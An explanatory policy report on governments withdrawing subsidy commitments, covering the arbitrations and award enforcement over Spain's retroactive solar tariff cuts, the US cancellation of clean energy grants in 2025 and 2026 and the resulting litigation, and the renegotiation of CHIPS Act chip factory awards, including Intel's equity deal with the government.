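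Foreign owners could also bring claims under the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects investors from one member country who invest in energy in another. The treaty requires governments to give these investors "fair and equitable treatment" and lets them take a government to international arbitration without going through its courts first. The arbitrators can order the government to pay damages, but they can't restore a tariff.

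Whether an investor counted as foreign depended on where its company was registered. The money behind 9REN came from First Reserve, a US investment firm, but the United States is not a member of the treaty, so the claim came from a company in Luxembourg. Spain objected that the Luxembourg company was a mere letterbox, but the tribunal disagreed and heard the case. NextEra, another US company, sued through Dutch subsidiaries. Two identical solar plants could therefore have suffered the same cut, but only the one with a Luxembourg or Dutch owner had a realistic chance of compensation.

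### What the tribunals treated as a promise

Most of the cases depended on the doctrine of legitimate expectations, under which a government treats an investor unfairly if it goes back on something the investor could reasonably rely on when investing. The expectation must come from what the government said or did. Arbitrators agreed on this but disagreed about whether a decree addressed to investors in general could create such an expectation.

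Spain won the first case, Charanne, in January 2016. The investors had challenged only the 2010 measures, according to Soriano Llobera and Garcia Cueto's note on the award. The majority held that a decree was not a specific commitment to these investors, and that without one they could expect only that any changes to the rules would be reasonable and proportionate. It found that limiting the hours and years eligible for the tariff met that test. One of the three arbitrators, Guido Santiago Tawil, dissented because he thought investors who had met every condition in the decree were entitled to rely on it.

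Investors began to win once tribunals considered the 2013–2014 reform. In May 2017 a tribunal ordered Spain to pay €128 million to Eiser, an investor in three solar-thermal plants, which use the sun's heat to drive turbines. Energy and Climate Law's *Spain's Winning Streak in ECT Arbitration on Renewable Energy* (2017) explains that the tribunal read the treaty as protecting investors against a fundamental change in the rules. The size of the cut also mattered, and CMS's *Drastic changes in renewable energy laws trigger damages award* reports that one plant lost 66% of its expected revenue. An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2020, but only because an arbitrator had not disclosed his long professional relationship with one of the investor's experts, according to Global Arbitration Review's *Undisclosed expert ties prove fatal to ICSID award* (2020).

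NextEra, which had two solar-thermal plants of 49.9 MW each, began a similar claim in 2014, according to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*. It argued that it would never have invested without the old framework, which paid for each unit of electricity produced and gave certainty about the rates. Spain answered that NextEra should have known the rules could change, according to a summary published by IISD, a Canadian research institute. The tribunal accepted that Spain could amend its rules, but held that NextEra could expect Spain not to change them so much that its plants were no longer viable. In May 2019 it ordered Spain to pay €290.6 million in damages and two-thirds of the costs of the proceedings, according to Scalco's *Spain is ordered to pay damages of EUR 290.6 million*.

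Charanne and NextEra are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because Spain had cut the number of hours for which Charanne's investors received the tariff but had abolished NextEra's tariff altogether. Under this case law, a government that trims a support scheme has a fair chance of winning, while one that replaces the scheme for existing plants will probably lose.

The 9REN tribunal went further and treated the text of the 2007 decree itself as the promise. It found that 9REN could expect the 2007 tariff to last for the working life of seven of its eight plants. The eighth used the same technology and suffered the same cuts, but the tribunal found no such expectation for it because it had registered in 2011, under the 2008 decree. That decree had no sentence exempting existing plants and stated that the government "may" modify the payments from 2012.

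Other tribunals took a narrower view. A Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal rejected a large group of solar investors' main claim, that the 2007 tariff could not be changed, and considered compensation only on the basis of the reasonable return. The tribunal hearing the German company BayWa's claim also found no right to the old tariff, but it objected to the way Spain had recovered past payments. It awarded €22 million, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Baywa RE AG v Kingdom of Spain* (2026). Arbitrators still disagreed in 2024, when two of the three in the DCM case found that Spain had breached the treaty and the third dissented. Investors with comparable plants who relied on the same decree therefore recovered most of their loss, a small part of it or nothing, and much depended on which arbitrators heard the case.

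### Spain's defense

Spain has a better case than its record in arbitration suggests. Under the 1997 electricity law, the basis for all the later decrees, subsidies were meant to give "reasonable rates of return with reference to the cost of money". Anyone who read the law could see that the 2007 tariff was a way of delivering that return. As the cost of solar panels fell quickly, the tariff became much more generous than the government had intended.

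The debt was also an emergency. By 2012 Spanish households and companies paid more for electricity than the European average, and the energy regulator called the gap between costs and revenue unsustainable. Spain was in a deep recession, and higher bills would have fallen on people who had no part in the solar boom. Cutting support only for new plants would have saved very little, because the expensive ones were already running.

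The reform did leave investors with a return. The tribunal rejected 9REN's argument that Spain had expropriated its plants, noting that they still earned about 7.9%. First Reserve had wanted at least 11–12% on its own money, but that figure is hard to compare with the 7.9%, which is a return on the whole plant, including the part financed by banks.

The defense is weaker when applied to how Spain made the cuts. The government had caused the problem by offering a high price with no cap on volume, then leaving the offer open for a year after builders had nearly reached the target. Its own energy regulator had said in 2008 that the law could change for existing plants, but that abrupt changes called for transition periods or, where appropriate, compensation. Spain instead changed the rules five times in about four years. Recovering past payments is the hardest part to justify, because owners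 had earned that money lawfully and many had already used it to repay their loans.

### Collecting the money

Daily Jus' *2025 arbitration year in review Spain* (2026) counts 52 claims against Spain and 27 losses, and puts the amount Spain still owes at about $1.5 billion. El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026) counts 27 unpaid awards worth €1.75 billion. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the total above €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs. The highest of these figures is about 8% of the tariff debt at its 2013 level.

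Spain says that European Union law forbids it to pay. The EU's highest court has ruled that investors from one EU country can't use this kind of arbitration against another EU country. The European Commission also says that compensation for a lost subsidy is itself a subsidy, which is illegal without the Commission's approval. Chambers reports that in 2025 the Commission applied this to an award won by the investor Antin and ordered Spain not to pay Antin or anyone who had acquired its rights. A Swedish appeals court declared another award, to Foresight, invalid on similar grounds. An EU investor with an award against Spain therefore has little chance of collecting inside the EU.

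Courts outside the EU have mostly taken the opposite view. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Non-EU Courts on the Enforcement of Spain's Intra-EU Arbitration Awards* surveys rulings in Switzerland, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States that upheld the awards. These courts all reasoned that Spain agreed to arbitration when it joined the treaty and can't use EU law to escape that. An Australian court ordered Spain to pay about €469 million on four awards, including NextEra's and 9REN's. Several investors have sold their awards to Blasket Renewable Investments, which pursues payment around the world.

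The most important rulings of 2026 came from the United States. On June 29 the Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal, according to Economía Digital's *El Supremo de EEUU da un revés a España* (2026). In August a federal judge allowed two European investors to start seizing Spanish assets to satisfy an award of more than $156 million, according to Mealey's *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says* (2026). El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) reports that US courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain by early October. Spain is still fighting the cases, now relying on issues that the Trump administration raised in them, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*.

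Collecting on a judgment is difficult because government property such as embassies is generally immune from seizure. Investors have to find commercial assets or money that third parties owe to Spain, and some have pursued the fees that airlines pay for air traffic control. In October 2026, Spain lost an appeal in Singapore over €291 million, an amount that matches the NextEra award. News followed two days later that Spain had won in Belgium against Blasket and recovered €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

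Spain and the EU have since left the Energy Charter Treaty. Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain* (2025) dates the withdrawal to June 28, 2025. Leaving doesn't affect pending cases or existing awards, but new investors will have to rely on Spanish and EU courts.

### Later investment and the cost of borrowing

Investors charged more for capital in Spain after the cuts. The EU-funded DiaCore project, which interviewed investors and bankers, put the cost of capital for onshore wind farms in 2014 at about 10% in Spain and about 4% in Germany. A plant financed over 20 years needs roughly 60% more income each year at 10% than at 4%. Some of the difference came from Spain's banking crisis, which made all borrowing expensive, and the interviews don't show how much came from the tariff cuts.

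*The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (Sendstad, Hagspiel and colleagues, 2022) compares countries and estimates that retroactive cuts reduced the rate of investment by about 45% for solar power and 16% for onshore wind. The countries that made such cuts were often in financial trouble, so the true effect of the cuts may be smaller.

Solar construction in Spain eventually recovered. The country added almost no capacity between 2014 and 2018, then built more than 4,000 MW in 2019 alone. By then, panels were so cheap that a plant could cover its costs by selling at the market price or through a private contract with a large electricity buyer, without a government tariff.

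## US clean energy grants canceled in 2025 and 2026

Spain's solar investors relied on a decree, but the US recipients of clean energy grants had signed agreements with the federal government, and one group had already received its money in a bank account. The second Trump administration canceled the grants anyway. Judges have since ruled for many of the recipients, but little of the money has moved.

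Most of the grant money came from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, President Biden's climate law. The act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $27 billion for a Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund. EPA awarded $20 billion of that to eight nonprofits to lend to clean energy projects, and $7 billion to Solar for All, a program to put solar panels on the homes of low-income households. The Energy Department made separate awards for batteries, hydrogen, power grids and energy efficiency.

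| Program | Sum | Legal form | How the administration canceled it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund | $20 billion | Grants that EPA paid in advance into accounts at Citibank | Freeze in February 2025, termination letters in March | A court order bars termination, but the money is still frozen |
| Solar for All | $7 billion | Signed grants, mostly not yet paid out | EPA ended the whole program in August 2025 | Recipients are suing for damages |
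| Energy Department awards, October 2025 | $7.56 billion | Signed awards for individual projects | Letters to 315 recipients | Courts have restored at least 18 awards, worth about $110 million |

### How EPA froze money that had already left the Treasury

With an ordinary grant, the agency keeps the money until the recipient claims it. EPA instead paid the $20 billion in grants into accounts at Citibank, where the nonprofits could draw on them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank*, the bank served as a financial agent under an account control agreement with EPA, a type of contract that gives someone other than the account holder certain rights over the account. Citibank also had an agency agreement with the Treasury, so it owed duties to both the nonprofits and the government.

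In mid-February 2025, after EPA's new leaders publicly attacked the grants, the nonprofits lost access to their accounts. Climate United Fund, which had the largest grant at almost $7 billion, sued on March 8. It accused Citibank of breach of contract and of conversion, which means wrongfully keeping someone else's property. Citibank defended itself partly by citing the instructions it had received. EPA sent the termination letters on March 11.

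This was an attempted clawback in the strict sense. The government could start it without a court order because it only needed the bank to stop paying.

### The accusations

EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, accused the nonprofits of mismanagement and potential fraud. On Fox News, he called the fund "a clear-cut case of waste and abuse" and said he considered it criminal (Phillis, 2026, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*). The termination letters gave more reasons, including the award process, "programmatic fraud, waste, and abuse" and a poor fit with the agency's priorities.

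Two pieces of evidence come up repeatedly. The first is a secret recording the activist group Project Veritas made in December 2024, in which an EPA adviser compared the agency's last weeks under Biden to "throwing gold bars off the Titanic". The second is the recipients' thin finances. *En Banc DC Circuit Reinstates Funding Of The Most Corrupt Program* (Menton, 2026), an essay hostile to the program, quotes EPA figures that Coalition for Green Capital spent $1.42 million in 2023 and then received $5 billion, and that Power Forward Communities reported total revenue of $100 in the year before its $2 billion grant.

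Several recipients were new organizations that existing lenders or charities had set up to apply together, so they had no revenue to report. Justice Climate Fund, for example, described itself as "purpose-built" to apply on behalf of a group of community lenders. These new organizations also had no record of handling billions of dollars, so the figures support a worry about oversight, but not an accusation of fraud. The recording does not fit the timeline well, because EPA chose the three largest recipients in April 2024 and had to commit all the money by September 30, before the election.

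Judge Tanya Chutkan, who heard the case in federal district court in Washington, asked the government for evidence of fraud. EPA provided none and shifted to more general concerns about oversight, according to *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* (Phillis, 2026).

### Four rulings on the same money

On March 18, 2025, Chutkan temporarily barred EPA from carrying out the terminations and Citibank from moving the money. On April 15 she extended these restrictions with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues, and ordered Citibank to pay expenses that the nonprofits had properly incurred before the freeze. A day later the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the payment order and barred everyone from taking any action with the disputed funds.

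In July, while the appeal was pending, Congress repealed the section of the 2022 act that had created the fund and rescinded its "unobligated balances". The nonprofits argued that the rescission did not cover their money because all of it was obligated. The government answered that "EPA cannot violate a statute that no longer exists".

On September 2, 2025, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 for EPA. The Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A* summarizes the reasoning. Judge Rao held for the majority that most of the claims were "essentially contractual", so the district court had no power to hear them. The district court could hear the separation-of-powers claim, but Rao found that it had no merit because EPA had already done what the act required by issuing the grants. The majority also thought the nonprofits could wait, since a court could later compensate them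 with money. Judge Pillard dissented, objecting that the "garden-variety" contract dispute the majority described bore little resemblance to what the government had done.

The full D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside in December and heard the case again. In its very short judgment of August 4, 2026, *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (2026), six of the ten judges kept the ban on terminating the grants. They held that EPA had tried to end the grants and take back the money only because it disagreed with the policy, and had likely violated Congress's instruction to spend the money. The other four would have lifted the ban, though one of them, Chief Judge Srinivasan, would have kept it if Congress had not repealed the section, which would have made the vote 7 to 3.

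The judges split 5 to 5 on the rest of the injunction, including the order to pay. A tie leaves the lower court's order standing but sets no precedent. They also tied on whether the repeal frees EPA to cancel the grants from now on, subject only to the terms of the agreements. Judge Millett, who cast the sixth vote for the ban, took a middle position. Congress had also taken away the money for administering the fund, and Millett thought a court probably could not make EPA pay for that work from its general budget.

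The nonprofits were due to regain access to about $17 billion the following week, but they agreed to leave it frozen while the government appealed. The deal avoided an emergency request to the Supreme Court that the nonprofits might have lost (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket*). If the Court takes the case, the wait could last until summer 2027, more than two years after the freeze began.

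Money that Coalition for Green Capital withdrew from its Citibank account before the D.C. Circuit suspended the payment order in April 2025 turned out to be much more secure than money still in the account. In October 2026, the court confirmed that the suspension didn't apply to the withdrawn funds, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

On November 2, 2026, EPA and Citibank each asked the Supreme Court to review the case. In its petition, the government asks whether the case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims and whether a claim based on a repealed law can support the injunction. As of December 3, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case, according to *EPA climate grants* (Johansson, 2026). EPA calls the $16 billion dispute the largest grant cancellation case ever.

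### Breach of contract or unlawful act

Almost every canceled grant raises the question of which court can hear a challenge. Nobody can sue the US government unless Congress has consented, which it has done in two laws. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask an ordinary federal court to undo an unlawful agency action, as long as they are not asking for damages. The Tucker Act lets people sue over broken contracts, and courts have interpreted it to mean that only the Court of Federal Claims can hear such claims above $10,000. That court can award money but cannot reinstate a grant.

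Canceling a grant can look like a breach of contract, because the government broke its agreement with the recipient. But the agency may also have ignored the law that created the program or violated the Constitution, which would be unlawful even if the recipient had signed nothing.

An ordinary court can restore a grant within months, while there is still a project to continue. Compensation from the claims court comes later, and the amount is uncertain. A nonprofit that planned to lend out its whole grant had no profit to lose, so the government could argue that it owes little more than the cost of closing the office. The intended borrowers have no agreement with the government.

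The Supreme Court considered which court should hear challenges to canceled grants in two short emergency orders in 2025. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, it sided with the administration over canceled teacher-training grants because the challenge probably belonged in the claims court. In August, it let the National Institutes of Health go ahead with canceling thousands of research grants. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided the August case, recognized that the rules can lead to "two-track litigation", in which a recipient may have to challenge the agency's general policy in an ordinary court and the loss of its own grant in the claims court.

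The orders left room for disagreement, and lower courts have applied them differently. In August 2026 the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, barred agencies from freezing grants en masse but said that courts could not order them to pay, as Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*. The ruling roughly follows Barrett's division. In June 2026, two district judges reached opposite results within ten days of each other. One, in Washington State, sent a dispute over Solar for All to the claims court. The other, in South Carolina, reversed EPA's cancellation of a $2.8 billion program of environmental justice grants, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Termination of Billions in Green Grants Struck Down in Court* (2026). That judge relied on Congress's instruction to keep the grants available through September 2026.

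| What the recipient argues | Which court hears it | What the recipient can win |
|---|---|---|
| The agency broke the grant agreement | Court of Federal Claims | Money |
| The agency violated the law that created the program | Disputed, and now before the Supreme Court in the Citibank case | If an ordinary court can hear it, the grant itself |
| The agency's general policy is unlawful | Ordinary federal court | An end to the policy, but not necessarily the grant |
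| The cancellation violated the Constitution | Ordinary federal court, according to judges in Washington | The grant itself |

The Supreme Court's ruling in the Citibank case would matter most for the second row of the table. If the justices treat such claims as contractual, an administration could end almost any signed grant and risk only having to pay damages later. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words*, written by a supporter of the nonprofits, concedes that the justices' earlier orders give good reason to expect a ruling for the government.

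### Solar for All

The Solar for All recipients had signed agreements too, but most of their money was still with the government. In August 2025, a month after Congress repealed the fund, Zeldin announced the end of the program, saying that EPA no longer had the legal authority or money to run it. The recipients think this misreads the repeal, because Congress rescinded only money that EPA had not obligated. The Virginia Department of Energy told the claims court that EPA had obligated its grant by February 2025, five months before the repeal.

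About two dozen states and other entities sued for damages in the Court of Federal Claims in October 2025 and also asked a district court in Washington State to reverse the cancellation. In January 2026 the claims court paused its case for three months because of the district court case. On June 1, nearly eight months after the states first sued, the district judge dismissed that case and ruled that the dispute belonged in the claims court. The judge reasoned that the states wanted "a retroactive reinstatement of their grants", according to Bloomberg Law's *State Solar for All Dispute Belongs in Claims Court, Judge Rules* (2026).

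Several nonprofits filed their own suits in the claims court that summer. The Center for Rural Affairs in Nebraska, which lost a $62 million grant, argues that its agreement let EPA terminate only for waste, fraud or abuse, or if the recipient had misrepresented its eligibility, and that EPA showed none of these (Bloomberg Law, *Solar for All Grant Termination Was Unlawful, Says Complaint*, 2026). If the agreement does say that, the center has a strong case for breach. Winning would bring it money but would not revive the program.

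### The Energy Department's October list

The Energy Department canceled 24 awards, worth more than $3.7 billion, on May 30, 2025, during a review of grants from the Biden years. On October 1, the first day of a government shutdown, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced on social media that the administration was canceling nearly $8 billion of "Green New Scam funding" and listed 16 states, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

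The next day the department said that the projects "were not economically viable" and would not give taxpayers a good return. Recipients then got letters with only "Department of Energy" typed at the top, and a week later they got identical letters on official letterhead. The letters said that the awards did not fit the administration's "goals, policies and priorities". That wording is close to a government-wide termination clause that a judge later barred the administration from using for such cuts.

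The City of Saint Paul, the Environmental Defense Fund and four other groups sued. They argued mainly that the department had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by choosing which grants to cancel according to how a state had voted. Breach of the grant agreements was not their main argument. The government conceded that a state's politics was "a primary reason" for the selection and that the groups' grants were comparable to others it had kept. For example, the department had canceled awards for methane monitoring in Appalachia to recipients in California and Illinois but kept nearly identical ones to recipients in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania.

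In January 2026, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the recipients in *City of Saint Paul v. Wright* (2026). He applied the most lenient constitutional test, which asks only whether a distinction is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The government said it was matching grants to its energy priorities, but it could not explain how the votes of a state's residents were relevant to those priorities. It compared the cuts to pork-barrel spending, in which members of Congress steer money to their own districts. Mehta replied that such spending can have a rational purpose, but that the government had offered none for these cuts. On jurisdiction, he held that the Supreme Court's 2025 orders covered claims under the Administrative Procedure Act but not claims under the Constitution.

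Mehta stressed that the ruling was narrow. An agency may take politics into account, but the government lost because it admitted that politics had decided the matter and offered no other explanation. A future administration could avoid the same result by recording a technical reason for each cancellation.

The ruling restored seven awards worth $27.6 million. In June 2026 Mehta restored 11 more, worth $82.1 million, after the department agreed to a similar statement of facts. Together these awards come to about 1.5% of the $7.56 billion. Mehta refused to bar the department from targeting the first group of recipients again because they had not shown an imminent threat, so the ruling does not protect them from a new cancellation on other grounds.

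In July, the department made a larger admission in a class action by University of California researchers. It accepted that it had not put any grant on the October list for a "programmatic, statutory, cost-reduction, or performance-based" reason, according to RBN Energy, an energy consultancy. This contradicted Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had called the cuts "business decisions". Thirteen states have sued separately, arguing that the same cancellations violate the separation of powers.

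Any legal victory will come late for some recipients. California's hydrogen hub, which lost $1.2 billion in federal funding, effectively stopped operating and laid off all its full-time staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *California sues Trump over $1.2 billion cut to clean hydrogen energy hub*.

### The case for canceling, and the recipients' reply

The October list is the weakest part of the administration's record. Its lawyers make a broader argument that the Biden administration gave out the money haphazardly and with little oversight, sometimes to political allies. Congress had told EPA to commit the $20 billion by September 30, 2024, which explains the speed but doesn't show that the awards were sound. West Virginia and 23 other states backed EPA on appeal. The judges who first ruled for EPA also thought that the public interest favored "proper oversight and management of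 this multi-billion-dollar fund".

There is also a democratic argument for the cancellations. Voters chose a president who had campaigned against these programs, and outgoing officials should not be able to bind their successors by moving money to a bank. This argument has some force against a late transfer but less against an act of Congress, because the president's party also won Congress and could change the law. When Congress did so in July 2025, it took back only unobligated money, though the two sides dispute whether the repeal also freed EPA to cancel the rest.

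The recipients reply that an agency worried about oversight can audit a grantee, ask for more reports or suspend the one that misbehaved. EPA instead terminated all eight grants at once. The recipients also say the administration used contract terms to undo a spending decision that belonged to Congress. Bob Wagman, head of the association of lawyers who practice in the claims court, told Phillis that the administration's broad use of cancellations to make policy was new. He worried that the government could then support only programs with "a four-year life", and gave cancer research as an example of work that takes longer.

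The two positions differ mostly on whether a signed grant is a promise by the United States or by the administration that signed it. An efficient program would need commitments that outlast an administration, but the government would also need to be able to stop paying for failed projects. Allowing termination only with evidence of a recipient's own failures would give it that power without letting it cancel everyone's grants at once.

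### Did the beneficiaries protect the programs?

Biden's officials hoped that the 2022 act would be hard to repeal because so much of the investment would go to Republican areas. This plan deliberately applied the policy feedback theory, and its first half worked. E2, a business group that favors clean energy, found that nearly 60% of the large projects companies announced in the act's first two years, with about 85% of the investment, were in districts with Republican representatives. Eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders in August 2024 not to repeal all the energy tax credits, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025.

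In July 2025 Congress cut the credits anyway through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which most of the letter writers voted for. The act passed the House by 218 to 214, with only two Republicans against it, and passed the Senate on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

Congress ended the tax credits for electric car purchases after September 2025 and for home solar panels and insulation at the end of that year. Wind and solar farms kept theirs only if they started construction by July 4, 2026, or were running by the end of 2027. Credits for battery storage, nuclear power, carbon capture and most clean energy factories remain available into the 2030s, with new limits on ties to China.

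The pattern partly supports the theory. Factory owners and power companies had workers, sites and a member of Congress to call. The House had proposed a 60-day window for wind and solar farms, but senators from Alaska and Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, helped win the extra year. A household that has already claimed its car credit has nothing left to defend, and people who would have bought a car in 2027 do not think of themselves as a group. But cost also mattered, because ending the credits for cars and for wind and solar farms saved a lot of money, and Republicans needed savings to pay for other tax cuts.

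EPA froze the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund's accounts while its nonprofit grantees were still setting up their lending, when stopping the program would cost the government the least. Few borrowers had built anything with the money, so the fund had almost no borrowers to defend it in July 2025.

The Energy Department's cancellations are a sharper test, because officials chose from a common list of 624 grants that the department's review had marked for termination. The administration cut 284 of them in October, by the department's later count, and spared the other 340. All but one of the canceled grants had a recipient or work site in a state that had voted for Harris and had two senators who caucused with the Democrats. Workers and suppliers in those states depended on the grants as much as those elsewhere did, but their senators had no influence over the administration. The Pacific Northwest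 hydrogen hub lost its funding even though one of its three states was Montana, which had voted for Trump.

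## US chip factory subsidies after the 2025 change of government

The Trump administration ended clean energy grants by letter, but it kept the chip factory awards it inherited from President Biden and reopened their terms. As of July 2026, it had not publicly canceled or reduced any of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The biggest change came in August 2025, when Intel gave the government 9.9% of its shares to receive grants it had already won.

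### The factory program

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 appropriated $39 billion to subsidize chip factories in the United States and another $11 billion for chip research. The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, and members of Congress worried about relying on factories in East Asia.

The Department of Commerce took more than two years to announce its first final award, in September 2024, and signed most of the others before Biden left office in January 2025. By July 2025 it had promised 19 companies $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). The largest grants went to Intel ($7.9 billion), the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron ($6.4 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). At the median project, the award covered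 14.2% of expected construction and equipment costs.

All of these are milestone awards. The original contracts listed 161 milestones, running from late 2024 to 2033, for stages such as finishing a building, installing equipment and reaching a minimum level of production. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) describes three kinds of deadline:

- The anticipated completion date is when the company expects to finish a milestone. Missing it costs the company nothing.
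- The due date is the last day on which finishing the milestone still earns the payment attached to it.
- The clawback date applies to the whole project. If the company misses it, Commerce may demand back money that it has already paid.

Suppose a company expects to finish a factory building in June 2027, with a due date of June 2028 and a clawback date at the end of 2030. If it finishes late, in January 2028, it still receives the installment for that building, but it loses that installment if it finishes in July 2028. If the whole factory is still incomplete after the clawback date, the company may have to return earlier installments too.

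Commerce had paid out only $6 billion by July 2025, so the new administration controlled about $25 billion that companies were counting on.

### The tax credit

The same law created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spends on qualifying chip factories and equipment. Any eligible company can claim it without being selected by Commerce, so a president who wanted to take it away from one company would have to find that company ineligible or persuade Congress to change the law for the whole industry.

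In July 2025, Congress raised the chip tax credit from 25% to 35% for factories and equipment that enter service after 2025, in the same act that cut the credits for electric cars, wind and solar. The change raised the credit on $20 billion of qualifying spending from $5 billion to $7 billion. A grant at the median share would add about $2.8 billion. Most of the federal support for a typical factory therefore comes from the tax credit, the form of support that is hardest to withdraw from a single company.

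However, the credit covers only projects that start construction before December 31, 2026, unless Congress extends it.

The higher credit also gave the administration an argument for reopening the grants. Commerce had set each grant at the amount it thought would make the project profitable enough to build, after counting the tax credit. It made most of those calculations when the credit was 25%, so some companies now had more support than Commerce had thought they needed.

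### From repeal to renegotiation

In March 2025 Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use the leftover money to reduce the debt, arguing that tariffs would bring factories to the United States more effectively than subsidies. Congress kept the program. At the end of that month, Trump created an office in the Commerce Department to manage the awards, and the White House said one of its goals was to negotiate better deals than Biden had.

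In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that public funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Only 2 of the 40 projects were at 5% or less. A company could meet this benchmark by accepting a smaller grant or by promising to build more. TSMC and Micron promised to build more, and Micron received an extra $275 million. No company has publicly given up part of its grant. Samsung's $4.7 billion grant was 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment, and it would have to invest nearly $119 billion to reach 4% without a cut.

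Blackmon and Zeckhauser's explanation for why governments keep their promises fits this program better than it fits the clean energy grants. The administration disliked the subsidies but still wanted the factories, so it had a reason not to frighten the companies building them. The recipients also had construction sites and signed contracts. Half of the original projects were in Arizona, New York and Texas, which gave the projects defenders in both parties.

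The companies that had not yet signed final contracts did worse, as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's applicants had. According to the Congressional Research Service, 12 companies with preliminary agreements for 18 projects still had no final award in June 2026.

### What GAO found in 2026

By July 2026 the program had grown to 49 projects at 24 companies. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded by April, or 42%. But Intel received $7.9 billion of that, because its new deal released the unpaid remainder of its award. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22%.

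The slow pace is mostly due to construction schedules. Outside Intel, 11 companies had completed 24 milestones by April 2026, all by the due date and about half by the anticipated date. Of the 125 milestones still in progress, nine were past their anticipated dates. Commerce paid the contracted amount for 18 of the 24 completed milestones, and GAO found valid reasons for the differences in the other six. These figures give little sign that Commerce was withholding money it owed for factories.

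The Commerce Department amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Many of the changes were modest and suited the recipients. One company moved its project to another site in the same state. Another pushed back the deadlines on two projects, which will now finish two years later, so that it could add a new project elsewhere that would open sooner.

The new awards reflect a larger change in the program's purpose. Of the five companies that won grants between August 2025 and July 2026, only Bosch and Powerex work on chips. The other three produce metals and magnets. They received about 70% of the $765 million in new grants, and all three gave Commerce equity. USA Rare Earth gave shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same amount, which makes the grant hard to distinguish from a stock purchase. It also gave warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) in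 return for a $1.3 billion loan.

### Intel's August 2025 deal

Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its factory award by August 2025, which left $5.7 billion unpaid. The government had also promised Intel about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a separate program to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

In early August, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on August 11. A Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, then told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call, which became public in a lawsuit. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Shapiro also urged the company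 to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The minutes of a board meeting describe the proposed terms as not "attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days after that meeting.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, a notice to the US securities regulator, sets out the agreement. The government would pay the $5.7 billion as soon as practicable and the Secure Enclave money under that program's existing terms, for a total of $8.9 billion. In return it would get up to 433.3 million Intel shares at an average of about $20.47 each. Of these, 274.6 million were for the factory money, and the other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrived.

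#### What Intel gained and gave up

Intel received the rest of its factory subsidy on August 27, 2025, instead of over several years, and no longer had to meet the remaining milestones. The amended contract treated each project as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion, the size of the whole award, on eligible costs. Intel certified that it had already spent at least that much, so Commerce counted all six projects as complete on the day it amended the contract.

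Intel gave up stock for money that it had expected to receive without giving up any. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion and said the government had paid nothing for them. Even if Intel had been certain to lose the grants by refusing, it was exchanging about $11 billion of stock for $8.9 billion of cash. The board could still reasonably have accepted, because the deal freed Intel from costly construction deadlines and selling that much stock to private investors would also have meant a discount. But the deal makes most sense if the directors thought Intel would lose more than the grants by refusing.

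#### What the government gained and gave up

The government became Intel's largest shareholder. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters and could not sell its shares for a year. It also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage a sale of that business.

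The government gave up most of its power to make Intel finish particular factories. Commerce had assigned $1.5 billion of the award to a factory in Licking County, Ohio. Intel says the amended terms let it keep that money whether or not the factory opens, and according to GAO, Intel no longer has to report its progress on the old milestones. The amended contract required Intel to spend one dollar on a project for every dollar of the award, compared with about seven dollars in Commerce's contract with a typical recipient.

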